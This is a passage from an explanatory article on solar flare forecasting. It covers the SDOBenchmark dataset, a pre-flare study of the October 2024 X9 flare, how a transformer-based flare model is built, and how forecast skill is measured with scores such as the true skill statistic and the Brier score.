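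Correcting for this dimming is slow because the Sun has no feature of constant ultraviolet brightness to use as a reference. Researchers compare AIA with another instrument on SDO, which they check against a near-copy flown on a small rocket for a few minutes about every two years. Newer datasets such as SuryaBench apply these corrections. SDOBenchmark's page instead carries a warning that the images get darker over time. Solar activity also declined in the later years of the dataset, so a model could learn to associate darker images with fewer flares, which would no longer hold when activity rose again.

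Strong flares are scarce in the dataset, as they are on the Sun. If one in twenty of the 886 test samples had an M or X flare, there would be about 44 such samples, and each one a model missed would lower its true skill statistic (TSS) by more than 0.02. Small differences between two models' scores would then mean very little.

### The first published scores

Roman Bolzern published two baselines with the dataset. The first gives the same answer for every sample, which always results in a TSS of 0. The second, listed on the page as the "first competitive model", has a TSS of 0.45.

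However, the second baseline does worse on the dataset's own measure, the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the forecast flux and the real one. The competitive model has an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre, more than twice the fixed answer's 1.53 × 10⁻⁵.

This could happen if, say, ten of 100 regions produced an M5 flare and the rest almost nothing. A forecast of zero for every region would have an average error of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A model that got all ten flares exactly right, but also forecast an M5 for 20 of the quiet regions, would have twice that error, 10⁻⁵. Its TSS would be 0.78, though, and a forecaster would certainly prefer it. i4Ds argues that the mean absolute error makes up for the shortage of strong flares because it gives large fluxes more weight, but judging by its own two baselines, a forecast with no skill can still score well on this measure.

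A TSS of 0.45 is therefore the natural baseline for later models on this dataset. It is unclear from the press report whether Alatoom and Nikolaou's model scores higher.

### Three hours before an X9 flare

In June 2026, a month before the news of the model, Sharmila Kuthunur's Space.com article *Scientists find strange changes on sun* reported another possible route to earlier warnings. It describes changes that began about three hours before the X9.0 flare of 3 October 2024, in the same region 13842. The article is based on *Investigating Pre-flare Signatures in Spectroscopic Observations of an X9-class Solar Flare* (Seyfritz, Kazachenko and French, 2026).

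Seyfritz and colleagues mainly used data from IRIS, a NASA satellite that splits the light from a narrow slit into a spectrum. The slit happened to lie across the region's polarity inversion line for nearly five hours before the flare. They followed one spectral line of silicon, emitted by gas at about 80,000 kelvin, and measured the line's brightness, the gas's speed towards or away from Earth, and its turbulence. They estimated the turbulence from the line's width, after subtracting the widening that heat and the instrument cause.

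All three rose gradually over the last three hours. The turbulent speed increased from 20–30 kilometres per second early in the morning to about 60 by noon. The signals also rose and fell in cycles of roughly 7 to 10 and 18 to 21 minutes. Then, 17 minutes before the flare, the turbulence jumped, the line became nearly ten times brighter, and gas began to flow upwards at up to 50 kilometres per second. The team suggests that the magnetic field slowly became unstable before the flare, perhaps through a cascade of small reconnections.

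The late jump may simply have been a small flare. A C4.6 flare began in the same region at 11:57, one minute before the jump, and lasted until the X9.0 flare started at 12:15. Small flares often occur in active regions without an X9 following. An M-class flare had also occurred about four hours before the X9.0, so the observations contain little undisturbed time to compare with the rise. Until the last half hour, the strongest signals along the slit came from outside the inversion line.

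One event can show that a long build-up is possible and give other researchers specific signs to look for, but it can't show how often strong flares have such a build-up, or how often the same signs appear and nothing follows. Seyfritz told Space.com that he picked this flare because he expected it to be big enough to show the signs, so it may not be typical even of X flares.

The second unknown matters most for forecasting. If 20 of 1,000 cases led to a strong flare, and the signs appeared before all 20 but also in one in five of the quiet cases, they would appear 216 times, 196 of them in quiet cases. A forecaster who predicted a strong flare whenever the signs appeared would be right about nine per cent of the time.

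Larger surveys partly support this. Seyfritz and colleagues cite To and colleagues' 2025 study of 1,449 flares, in which turbulence at the feet of the loops rose before the X-rays did. The typical lead was 4 to 25 minutes for C and M flares, and up to 48 minutes for X flares. AAS Nova's *How Solar Flares Hint That They're About to Happen* adds that the earliest signs appeared 45 to 74 minutes before a flare's peak when there was an eruption, and 31 to 54 minutes before when there wasn't. These leads are useful but much shorter than three hours.

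The X1.8 flare on 9 October 2024, six days after the X9.0, is a reason for caution. *Multi-Wavelength Diagnostics of Pre-Flare Evolution with Aditya-L1* (2026), which uses data from India's solar observatory, found 13 brief brightenings before it. The ones in ultraviolet light did not overlap the site of the flare, and the two most prominent coincided with emission from other active regions. Researchers also don't agree on what qualifies as a precursor. According to *Investigation of possible precursors of solar flares in the active region 12230* (2025), there is no clear answer about what precursors are and how they relate to flares because the word is ambiguous and systematic statistics are lacking.

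Even if the X9 pattern proves common, it would be hard to find in SDOBenchmark's images. AIA and the GOES X-ray sensors recorded cycles of similar length before this flare, but mainly in the last 90 minutes. IRIS recorded them for longer, which Seyfritz and colleagues attribute to its greater sensitivity and resolution. Following an 18-minute cycle requires an image at least every nine minutes. AIA takes one every 12 seconds in the extreme ultraviolet, but an SDOBenchmark sample includes images from only four moments over a period of hours.

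## How the July 2026 model works

Alatoom and Nikolaou's model uses about 2.6 million pixel values to predict whether a region will produce a strong flare within 24 hours. 24 Канал describes four parts of the design. A Vision Transformer, a transformer adapted to images, relates distant parts of the region to each other. A few light convolutional layers detect small local patterns. An attention mechanism merges the ten channels, and temporal differencing highlights changes between consecutive images.

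The news article names these parts but doesn't give their sizes or the order in which the researchers connected them. Each part is a standard method with a public description, which is enough to outline how a sample moves through the model.

### Cutting an image into patches

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text. The network took in a sequence of words and word fragments and compared each one with every other. Doing the same with pixels would take far too much computation, because an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs.

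Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, got around this by cutting the image into square patches and treating each patch as a word. If the image is H pixels high and W pixels wide, and each patch is P by P pixels, the number of patches is

N = HW / P²

For example, patches of 16 by 16 pixels would divide a 256 by 256 pixel SDOBenchmark image into 256 patches, and the transformer would compare 65,536 pairs. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels would show finer structure, but there would be 1,024 of them and about a million pairs.

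A 16 by 16 patch from one channel holds 256 pixel values, or 2,560 if the model stacks all ten channels. The model multiplies these values by a matrix of learned weights to produce a fixed-length list of numbers, called the patch embedding. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe in detail, this list has 768 numbers.

Attention doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so without position information the model would give the same answer if they were shuffled. That would be a serious flaw in a flare forecast, because strong positive and negative fields are more dangerous side by side than at opposite ends of a region. The model therefore adds a position embedding to each patch, a learned list of numbers that depends only on the patch's place in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their model no information about which patches were neighbours,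 but in training it learned similar position embeddings for patches that were close together or in the same row or column.

The standard design also adds an extra item to the sequence, called the classification token, so an image with 256 patches becomes a sequence of 257 items. The token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final state serves as a summary of the image.

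### How attention relates the patches

In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers from every patch: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful to the patch, the key represents the kind it can supply, and the value is the information itself. To compare two patches, the model multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is large when the query and key match well.

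If Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, one row per patch, the full operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of patches. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each patch a weighted average of the values of all the patches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, compares this process to a memory in which a request retrieves contents according to how well their addresses match it.

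In an example with made-up numbers, a patch of positive magnetic field has the query (2, 1, 0, 1), and the model compares it with three other patches. Since d is 4, the model divides each dot product by √4 = 2.

| Other patch | Key | Dot product | Score after division | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative field across the boundary | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
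| Weaker field nearby | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Quiet surface | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Two thirds of the information the patch receives comes from the opposite field across the boundary, and hardly any from the quiet surface. Without the division by √d, the weights would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the patch would receive little information from anything but the best match.

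The effect gets much stronger with longer lists. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With d = 64, a typical score would be around 8 or −8, and e⁸ is almost 3,000. One patch would often get nearly all the weight before the model had learned anything. Small adjustments would then barely change the result, which makes training slow. Dividing by √d keeps the size of a typical score near 1, however long the lists are.

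A weighted average also blurs what it combines. To limit this, a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In a solar model, one head might link opposite magnetic polarities while another links the two feet of a coronal loop. But training determines these roles and may produce quite different ones. ViT-Base has 12 heads with 64 numbers each, which together make up the 768 numbers of a patch embedding.

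Attention is half of each transformer layer. The other half is a small neural network that processes every patch separately. If z stands for all the patch embeddings that enter a layer, the layer computes

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

MSA is the multi-head attention, MLP is the small network, and LN rescales the numbers to a common range. The "+ z" and "+ z′" mean that each half adds a correction to the embeddings instead of replacing them. ViT-Base repeats both halves 12 times.

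24 Канал reports that the Vision Transformer in the solar model encodes "global spatial dependencies", meaning relations across the whole image. Attention suits this task because it connects the two ends of an active region in a single layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathered information in their own model. In the lowest layers, some heads gathered it from most of the image, while others gathered it only from the area near each patch.

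### What convolution adds

A convolution moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. A simple illustration is a filter with the weights (−1, 0, 1) moving along a row of magnetic field readings, in gauss:

−200, −200, −200, 200, 200, 200

The filter fits in four positions and gives 0, 400, 400 and 0. It responds only where the field changes sign, so it detects a polarity inversion line. A neural network learns its filters' weights during training and uses many filters to detect different patterns.

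A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so once it has learned to detect a magnetic boundary in one corner, it can detect one in any other. A filter also needs few weights. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that covers ten channels has 90. Filters can be this small because of two assumptions built into every convolution, that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A Vision Transformer relies much less on these assumptions, so it has to learn most spatial relations from examples.

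Convolution takes many layers to connect distant points in an image. Each additional layer of 3 by 3 filters extends the reach by one pixel on each side, so a single output would need 128 layers to depend on both edges of a 256-pixel image. Most networks need fewer because they shrink the image along the way.

The small size of the dataset is probably the best argument for including convolutions in this model. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the transformers generally scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. They matched and then surpassed those networks only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. SDOBenchmark has 8,336 training samples, each with up to 40 images that share one label. ViT-Base has 86 million adjustable weights, or more than 10,000 for every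 training sample, so a model of that size could easily memorise the samples.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image first and the transformer receives its output instead of raw patches. The hybrids did slightly better than pure transformers when the computing budget was small, but the advantage vanished for larger models. This is only indirect support for the solar design, because all the models in that comparison trained on the same 300 million photographs. It is unclear whether Alatoom and Nikolaou also put the convolutions first or ran them alongside the transformer and joined the results.

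Another way to cope with scarce data is to start with a network already trained on other images. The news article doesn't mention such pretraining. In *ARENA*, Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026) faced a similar shortage with a model that forecasts flares from all the active regions on the disk at once. They chose a fairly small convolutional network with 11.2 million weights and no transformer, but still had to train it in extremely small steps because larger steps quickly worsened its forecasts on data outside the training set.

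24 Канал calls the solar model's convolutional layers "light", which normally means that they have few weights and need little computation. One common way to do this is a separable convolution, which first filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels. For example, an ordinary 3 by 3 layer that turns ten channels into 64 feature maps has 3 × 3 × 10 × 64 = 5,760 weights. A separable layer needs 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 weights for filtering and 10 × 64 = 640 for mixing, a total of 730.

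### Weighing the ten channels

Alatoom and Nikolaou use attention to merge the ten channels, which according to 24 Канал lets the model determine which wavelengths are most informative at a particular moment. Averaging the channels would be simplest, but it would shrink a warning sign that appears in only one channel to a tenth of its strength.

In the usual form of this method, the model computes a list of features hᵢ for each channel i, and a small learned function gives the channel a score sᵢ. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the merged result is the weighted sum of the features:

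αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

Bauer and colleagues merge active regions using the same arithmetic as the attention between patches. This step doesn't need a separate query for each region because it produces a single summary.

Suppose three channels have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the patch example. Suppose also that a feature measuring sudden brightening has a value of 0.9 in the 94 Å channel, 0.3 at 131 Å and 0 at 171 Å.

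| Method | Weights | Merged brightening |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |

The gap between plain averaging and attention widens with ten channels. If only the 94 Å channel shows the brightening, plain averaging reduces its signal from 0.9 to 0.09. Attention reduces it to about 0.41 if that channel has a score of 2 and the other nine have scores of 0.

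The scores depend on the images, so the weights can differ from one sample to the next. For example, the magnetic map might get the most weight while new magnetic field is rising through the Sun's surface, and the hot 94 Å channel might get the most once a region has started to flare.

A channel's contribution depends on both its weight and the strength of its features, so the weights alone don't rank the wavelengths by importance. In the example, a channel with a weight of 0.67 and a brightening of 0.1 would add 0.07 to the result, while one with a weight of 0.24 and a brightening of 0.9 would add 0.22. Researchers also can't check the channel weights directly, because there is no independent record of which wavelength signaled a flare.

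Attention also makes it simple to handle the many missing images in SDOBenchmark. Vaswani and colleagues exclude items by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the 94 Å image were missing in the example, the other two channels would have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The *Deep Space Weather Model*, which also uses ten channels, fills gaps with zeros, so a network has to learn to distinguish a blank image from a dark Sun. The press report doesn't cover how Alatoom and Nikolaou treat gaps.

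Evidence from other solar models on merging channels is mixed. The *Deep Space Weather Model* gives each channel its own weight between 0 and 1, so several can be high at once, whereas softmax weights must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. When its developers removed the module that contains this weighting, the true skill statistic fell from 0.543 to 0.438. But the module also contains convolutions, and the score without it varied widely between test periods (standard deviation 0.165). Removing a neighbouring module as well raised the score slightly, to 0.462, which suggests that much of the difference is noise.

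*A Deep Learning Framework for Predicting Solar EUV Irradiance During Significant Flares* (2026) tested a network with learned channel weights on 33 flares, leaving out one flare at a time. The network predicted the Sun's ultraviolet output during a flare, not whether a flare would happen. Its predictions were better with images from AIA and HMI together than with images from either instrument alone.

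Adding channels can also make forecasts worse. *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* cites a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues in which a network that used only the 94 Å channel had a true skill statistic of 0.92, while one that combined wavelengths reached about 0.75. Attention could reduce this problem by giving unhelpful channels low weights, but the model has to learn those weights from the same few samples.

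### Subtracting one image from the next

Temporal differencing is the simplest of the four parts. The model receives the change between successive images:

Dₜ = Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁

Xₜ is an image, or a set of features computed from it, at time step t. Four time steps give three differences. The illustration below follows two spots in a magnetogram, with readings in gauss.

| Spot | Four successive readings | Differences |
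|---|---|---|
| Old, stable sunspot | 900, 900, 905, 900 | 0, +5, −5 |
| New field rising through the surface | 100, 110, 150, 240 | +10, +40, +90 |

The old sunspot is far stronger than the new field and dominates every image. Subtracting each image from the next almost erases the sunspot and makes the new field visible, growing faster each time. A network could learn to do this subtraction itself, but supplying the differences leaves it with less to learn from a small dataset.

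Difference images don't show the absolute strength of the magnetic field. A region with a very strong but steady field would look the same as an empty patch of the Sun, so a forecaster would also want to keep the original images. 24 Канал reports that the researchers added differencing to emphasise the short-term development of magnetic structures, which suggests that the model uses both kinds of image.

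Alatoom and Nikolaou also chose to cover only the last hours before the forecast. Bauer and colleagues sample their data every two hours, arguing that most of the build-up before a flare takes hours to days and that images closer together would be largely redundant. If they are right, images a few minutes apart would differ by little except noise and rapid flickering.

Differencing magnifies alignment errors. The Sun's rotation carries a region about half a degree per hour, so software has to align the images before subtracting them. If a boundary separates fields of +500 and −500 gauss and one image is a single pixel out of place, the subtraction shows a false change of 1,000 gauss along the boundary. That is more than ten times the largest real change in the table, and it appears where a forecaster would look for signs of a flare.

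Subtracting one image from another also increases random noise. Bauer and colleagues put the noise in HMI's line-of-sight magnetograms at about ±7 gauss. If the errors in two images are independent, the noise in their difference is √2 times as large, or about 10 gauss. The new field's first increase, from 100 to 110 gauss, would be impossible to tell from noise, but the later increases would stand out.

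The order of clipping and taking differences also matters. Bauer and colleagues clip all magnetic readings to between −300 and 300 gauss, which keeps extreme values from dominating the network. If a model took differences between images after clipping, a field that grew from 400 to 900 gauss would appear unchanged. Missing images also remove information. If the second of four images is missing, two of the three differences between consecutive images are lost.

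24 Канал reports that the researchers found magnetic changes in the last few hours to carry critical information. The most direct test of this would be to retrain the model without data on these changes and measure how much worse it gets, but 24 Канал doesn't report such a comparison.

### From features to a forecast

These steps condense the sample into one list of numbers. A final layer usually turns such a list into a single score, s, which the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts into a probability. The forecast is "yes" if the probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. A score of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77, so the forecast would be "yes" at a cut-off of 0.5 and "no" at 0.8. Lowering the cut-off catches more flares but also causes more false alarms, so a claim about either is hard to judge without figures for both.

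All the parts of the model can learn together. Training starts with arbitrary weights, compares the model's answers with what happened on the Sun, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The researchers don't have to specify which filters to use, which patches to compare or which wavelengths to favour, but they do have to set the threshold, probably class M, for converting SDOBenchmark's peak fluxes into yes-or-no labels.

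Strong flares are also rare, so a model can reduce its average error considerably by always predicting no flare. Without a correction, the models that Bauer and colleagues trained did this for nearly every observation. Their most effective correction was to discard quiet cases from the training data until they equaled the flare cases in number. They left the test data unchanged, because a balanced test would make alarms look more reliable than they are. The news article does not cover how Alatoom and Nikolaou handled the imbalance.

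### The reported results

24 Канал reports that the model identified most of the dangerous regions with fewer false alarms than earlier methods, but gives no figures. It also reports that the model has "high stability" without explaining what the researchers measured.

It doesn't name the earlier methods or state whether the researchers ran them on the same samples, so the result is hard to assess. A model that caught 90 per cent of flares would catch a great majority, but if it also flagged 45 per cent of quiet regions, its true skill statistic would be only 0.45, the same as i4Ds lists for its own early model.

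A "low rate" of false alarms can also mean either that few quiet cases trigger an alarm or that few alarms are false, and the two rates can differ widely. In a test on part of 2017, Bauer and colleagues' model caught 92 per cent of the cases that led to a strong flare and raised false alarms in 12 per cent of the quiet ones. But 77 per cent of its alarms were false, because quiet cases were about 25 times as common. Alatoom's statement that false alarms stay at an "acceptable level" could refer to either rate, and what is acceptable depends on the cost of responding to an alarm.

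The researchers attribute some false alarms to regions that were ready to erupt but did not within the 24 hours. If they are right, better software alone could not remove these errors.

But "ready" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the model's prediction. Otherwise, any false alarm could count as a region that was ready and happened not to flare. One test would be to follow the falsely flagged regions for another day or two. If they were close to erupting, they should produce strong flares in that time much more often than regions the model classified as quiet. The flux labels in SDOBenchmark could also show how many false alarms came before a flare just below the limit, such as a C8, and how many came before no flare. 24 Канал doesn't report either check, or what share of the false alarms this explanation covers.

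### Moving to the full disk

At present, a person or another program has to find each active region and cut it out of the full image. The planned full-disk version of the model would have to cover the whole Sun.

Processing whole-disk images directly with a Vision Transformer would take a lot of computation. A full-resolution AIA image is 4,096 pixels on each side. Dividing it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels would produce 65,536 patches and about 4.3 billion pairs, the same number as comparing every pixel of an SDOBenchmark image with every other pixel. Larger patches or smaller images would reduce the computation. The FOXES model, which estimates current X-ray flux, divides the disk into 4,096 patches, or about 17 million pairs. Shrinking the disk to 256 by 256 pixels would return the computation to today's level, but each pixel would then cover 256 of the original pixels, and the magnetic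 boundaries inside a region would largely vanish.

Bauer and colleagues used an approach closer to the present design. Their software cuts out all the catalogued active regions (about seven on average, and sometimes as many as 24). One network processes each region, and attention merges the results into a single forecast for the Sun. The training labels recorded only whether a strong flare had occurred somewhere on the disk, so the researchers didn't need to know which region had produced it. This avoids many of the labelling errors that affect regional forecasts.

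The attention weights also indicated where the flare would come from. When there was more than one active region, the one with the largest weight produced the flare 87.1 per cent of the time, and the flaring region was always among the top two. The researchers could check this only for 2017 flares with a known source. Solar activity was declining that year, and the right region may be harder to single out when the disk is crowded with active regions.

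Either route would require new training data, because SDOBenchmark contains only cut-out regions of the Sun. A regional score would not apply to forecasts for the whole Sun, where a strong flare is more likely in any given forecast period and the model has to compare several regions.

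## How the skill of a forecast is measured

A yes-or-no flare forecast has four possible outcomes. A hit is a predicted flare that occurs, and a miss is an unpredicted flare. A false alarm is a predicted flare that does not occur within the forecast window, and a correct rejection is a correct forecast of no flare. Researchers calculate most scores for such forecasts from the counts of these outcomes.

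In an invented example, a model makes forecasts for 1,000 active regions, 50 of which produce a strong flare within 24 hours. The model predicts a strong flare for 135 of the regions.

| | Flare | No flare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 hits | 95 false alarms | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 855 correct rejections | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the formulas below, h, m, f and r stand for the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

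### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are right:

accuracy = (h + r) / (h + m + f + r)

The model in the example has an accuracy of 89.5 per cent, but a forecaster who never predicted a flare would reach 95 per cent. Accuracy is even more misleading for the strongest flares, which are rarer. Camporeale and Berger count X-class flares on 254 of the 9,828 days from 1998 to 2024, so a daily forecast of no X-class flare would have been right 97.4 per cent of the time while missing all 254 days that had one.

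Precision is the share of alarms that are right:

precision = h / (h + f)

In this example, 40 of the 135 alarms were correct, or about 30 per cent. The other 70 per cent or so were false, and this share is called the false alarm *ratio*. The false alarm *rate*, f / (f + r), is the share of quiet cases that trigger an alarm, here 10 per cent. The hit rate, or recall, h / (h + m), is the share of flares that were forecast, here 80 per cent.

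### The true skill statistic and the Heidke skill score

The true skill statistic (TSS) is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate:

TSS = h / (h + m) − f / (f + r) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

A forecast scores 0 if it always predicts a flare (1 − 1) or never predicts one (0 − 0). Random alarms also score about 0, because they flag about the same share of quiet cases as of flares. A forecast that is always wrong scores −1.

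Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 regions flare, and that the model's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. Its forecasts then include 400 hits, 100 misses, 50 false alarms and 450 correct rejections.

| Score | 50 regions flare | 500 regions flare |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 85% |
| Accuracy of never predicting a flare | 95% | 50% |
| Precision | 30% | 89% |
| TSS | 0.70 | 0.70 |
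| Heidke skill score | 0.39 | 0.70 |

The TSS stays the same when the ratio of flaring to quiet regions changes, because one of its two rates depends only on the flaring regions and the other only on the quiet ones. For this reason, Shao and colleagues consider it suitable for comparing models. But it stays the same only if the quiet cases remain equally difficult to classify. Removing all regions with C flares from a test, for example, would probably lower the false alarm rate and raise the TSS without improving the model.

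The TSS is also not very sensitive to false alarms when quiet cases are very common. If the model in the first example raised 190 false alarms instead of 95, its TSS would fall only from 0.70 to 0.60, but its precision would fall from 30 to 17 per cent. Nishizuka and colleagues point out that predicting too many flares tends to raise the TSS, and their own model scored 0.80 although 82 per cent of its alarms were false. Camporeale and Berger complain that some papers report a TSS above 0.9 without disclosing how many alarms were false.

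The Heidke skill score (HSS) measures how much better a forecast is than chance:

HSS = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Chance accuracy is what the same number of alarms would achieve if someone handed them out at random. In the first example, 13.5 per cent of regions get an alarm and 5 per cent flare. Random alarms would be right in 0.135 × 0.05 + 0.865 × 0.95 = 0.8285 of cases, so the HSS is (0.895 − 0.8285) / (1 − 0.8285), or about 0.39. The same formula in terms of the four counts is

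HSS = 2(hr − mf) / [(h + m)(m + r) + (h + f)(f + r)]

Unlike the TSS, the HSS drops when false alarms swamp the hits.

Two other common scores leave out correct rejections. The critical success index (CSI) is h / (h + m + f), and the F1 score is 2h / (2h + m + f). Since F1 equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), the two always rank forecasts in the same order, so leading on both is no more evidence of skill than leading on one.

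### Choosing the cut-off

Every score above depends on the cut-off at which a model's probability counts as an alarm. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for forecasts with no skill. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flare day had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen quiet day.

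The best cut-off for the TSS is usually far below 50 per cent. If a test has P flares and N quiet cases, each extra hit adds 1/P to the TSS and each extra false alarm subtracts 1/N. When the forecast gives a trustworthy probability p, raising an alarm improves the expected TSS if

p/P > (1 − p)/N, which simplifies to p > P/(P + N)

The best cut-off for the TSS is therefore the share of cases that flare. This share is 2.6 per cent for days with X flares, so missing one such day lowers the TSS as much as 38 false alarms. The best cut-off for accuracy is 50 per cent, however rare flares are.

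A forecaster has to choose the cut-off before knowing the results. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II. Benchmarks, Metrics and Performance Results* (Leka, Park and colleagues, 2019) does not report each method's highest possible TSS, because researchers commonly use the test data itself to find the best cut-off. The paper compares operational forecasts from several countries for 2016 and 2017, and no method was best overall. Two related methods from Trinity College Dublin ranked near the top on the TSS for M-class flares but near the bottom on the Appleman skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the more common outcome. With only 26 days of M or X flares in the test, each score was uncertain by about 0.10.

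### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures the probabilities directly, without a cut-off. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if a flare occurred and 0 if not:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts. A forecast of 70 per cent adds 0.09 to the sum if a flare occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, since exaggeration and excessive caution both make it worse.

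Like accuracy, the Brier score looks flattering when flares are rare. Forecasting a zero chance of an X flare every day from 1998 to 2024 would have scored 0.026, which is close to perfect. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a reference:

BSS = 1 − BS / BS(reference)

A Brier skill score (BSS) of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference forecast, and a negative score is worse. In *SHAPE*, Kadakol, Deshmukh and Bendre (2026) report a Brier score of 0.197 for their neural network against 0.235 for a constant forecast, which gives a BSS of about 0.16.

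A forecast is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often flares occur. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of a flare on each of 100 days, flares should occur on about 30 of them. Researchers check this with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of flares against the forecast probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the forecasts are well calibrated and below it if the probabilities are too high.

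A calibrated forecast can still fail to distinguish days when flares are more likely from days when they are less likely. Suppose that flares occur on 20 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of a flare every day. Another gives 60 per cent on 20 days, 12 of which have flares, and 10 per cent on the other 80, eight of which have flares. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second makes this distinction. The first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.12, so the second has a BSS of 0.25 relative to the first.

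The ROC curve depends only on how the forecast ranks the days, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every probability would ruin the calibration but leave the curve unchanged.

### Persistence and climatology

Forecasters need a reference forecast that is easy to produce and reasonably good. Persistence predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Climatology uses the historical frequency of flares, either over a long period or under similar conditions. Neither requires any knowledge of magnetic fields, so a method that uses such knowledge has to beat them before forecasters can conclude that the knowledge helps.

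Persistence is hard to beat because flares come in clusters. In Camporeale and Berger's data, the chance of an M flare is above 50 per cent on the day after one, compared with an average of 20.6 per cent. For X flares, the chance is around 20 per cent, compared with an average of 2.6 per cent. These chances fall with each day that passes without a flare and level off after about ten days. In Kadakol and colleagues' test, persistence had a TSS of 0.353 and their neural network had 0.351.

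A persistence forecast can never predict the first flare of a cluster, and it always predicts a flare on the day after the cluster ends. It can therefore score well without being a good warning system.

The climatological flare rate depends on the period used to calculate it. The usual Brier skill score uses the average rate over the test period as its reference, which a forecaster would not have known in advance. Sharpe and Murray (2018), in *Verification of Space Weather Forecasts issued by the Met Office*, found that the flare rate over the previous 120 days gave skilful predictions, and Leka, Park and colleagues adopted it as a reference. Forecasts can score badly even against a realistic reference if they overestimate the chance of flares, which Sharpe and Murray found the UK forecasts generally did.

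### How the US service forecasts flares

Forecasters at the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center (SWPC) begin with climatology. They give each sunspot group a McIntosh class, a code for its size and structure, and look up how often groups of that class have flared. They base the class on reports from US Air Force observatories around the world, picking the best report or averaging several (Crown, 2012, *Validation of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's Solar Flare Forecasting*).

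The forecaster may then raise or lower the probability based on how the region is developing, how often it has flared recently, or their own experience, according to Leka, Park and colleagues, who include an SWPC staff member. SWPC combines the regional probabilities into one for the full disk, which it may adjust for active regions that have just rotated out of view or are about to return. Images of the Earth-facing side can't show these regions.

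SWPC issues its first forecast at 22:00 Universal Time for the day that starts at midnight. It repeats these figures in a three-day forecast at 00:30 and normally updates them at 12:30. UK Solar Physics' *Flare Forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* explains that forecasters at Britain's Met Office also rely on experience to set the figures for days two to four.

The look-up table cannot be more accurate than the flare records it is based on. NOAA stopped applying its 0.7 scaling factor in December 2019, so older and newer records are on different scales. Janssens, Delouille and colleagues (2025), in *Solar flare rates and probabilities based on the McIntosh classification*, examine how this change affects the probabilities for each McIntosh class.

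### Testing 26 years of US forecasts

Camporeale and Berger's study grew partly out of a conversation with a representative of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, who said the SWPC forecast was used routinely on the assumption that it was skilful and regularly verified. They compared SWPC's daily probabilities with the flares that occurred from 1998 to 2024. M flares occurred on 2,021 of the 9,828 days.

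They used four baselines. Persistence repeats the current day's outcome. The other three use only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare of the same class. Climatology looks up how often flares occurred on past days with similar values of both. Logistic regression fits a formula in which the two values raise or lower the odds of a flare:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × (flare-free days) + β₂ × (sunspot number)

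Naive Bayes treats the length of a quiet spell and the sunspot number as independent evidence, although long quiet spells and low sunspot numbers tend to go together. Camporeale and Berger also averaged the baselines' probabilities. They retrained the three statistical models every month on earlier data only, as a forecasting office would have to.

The results for M flares one day ahead are below. The "best" cut-off is the one that gives each forecast its highest TSS.

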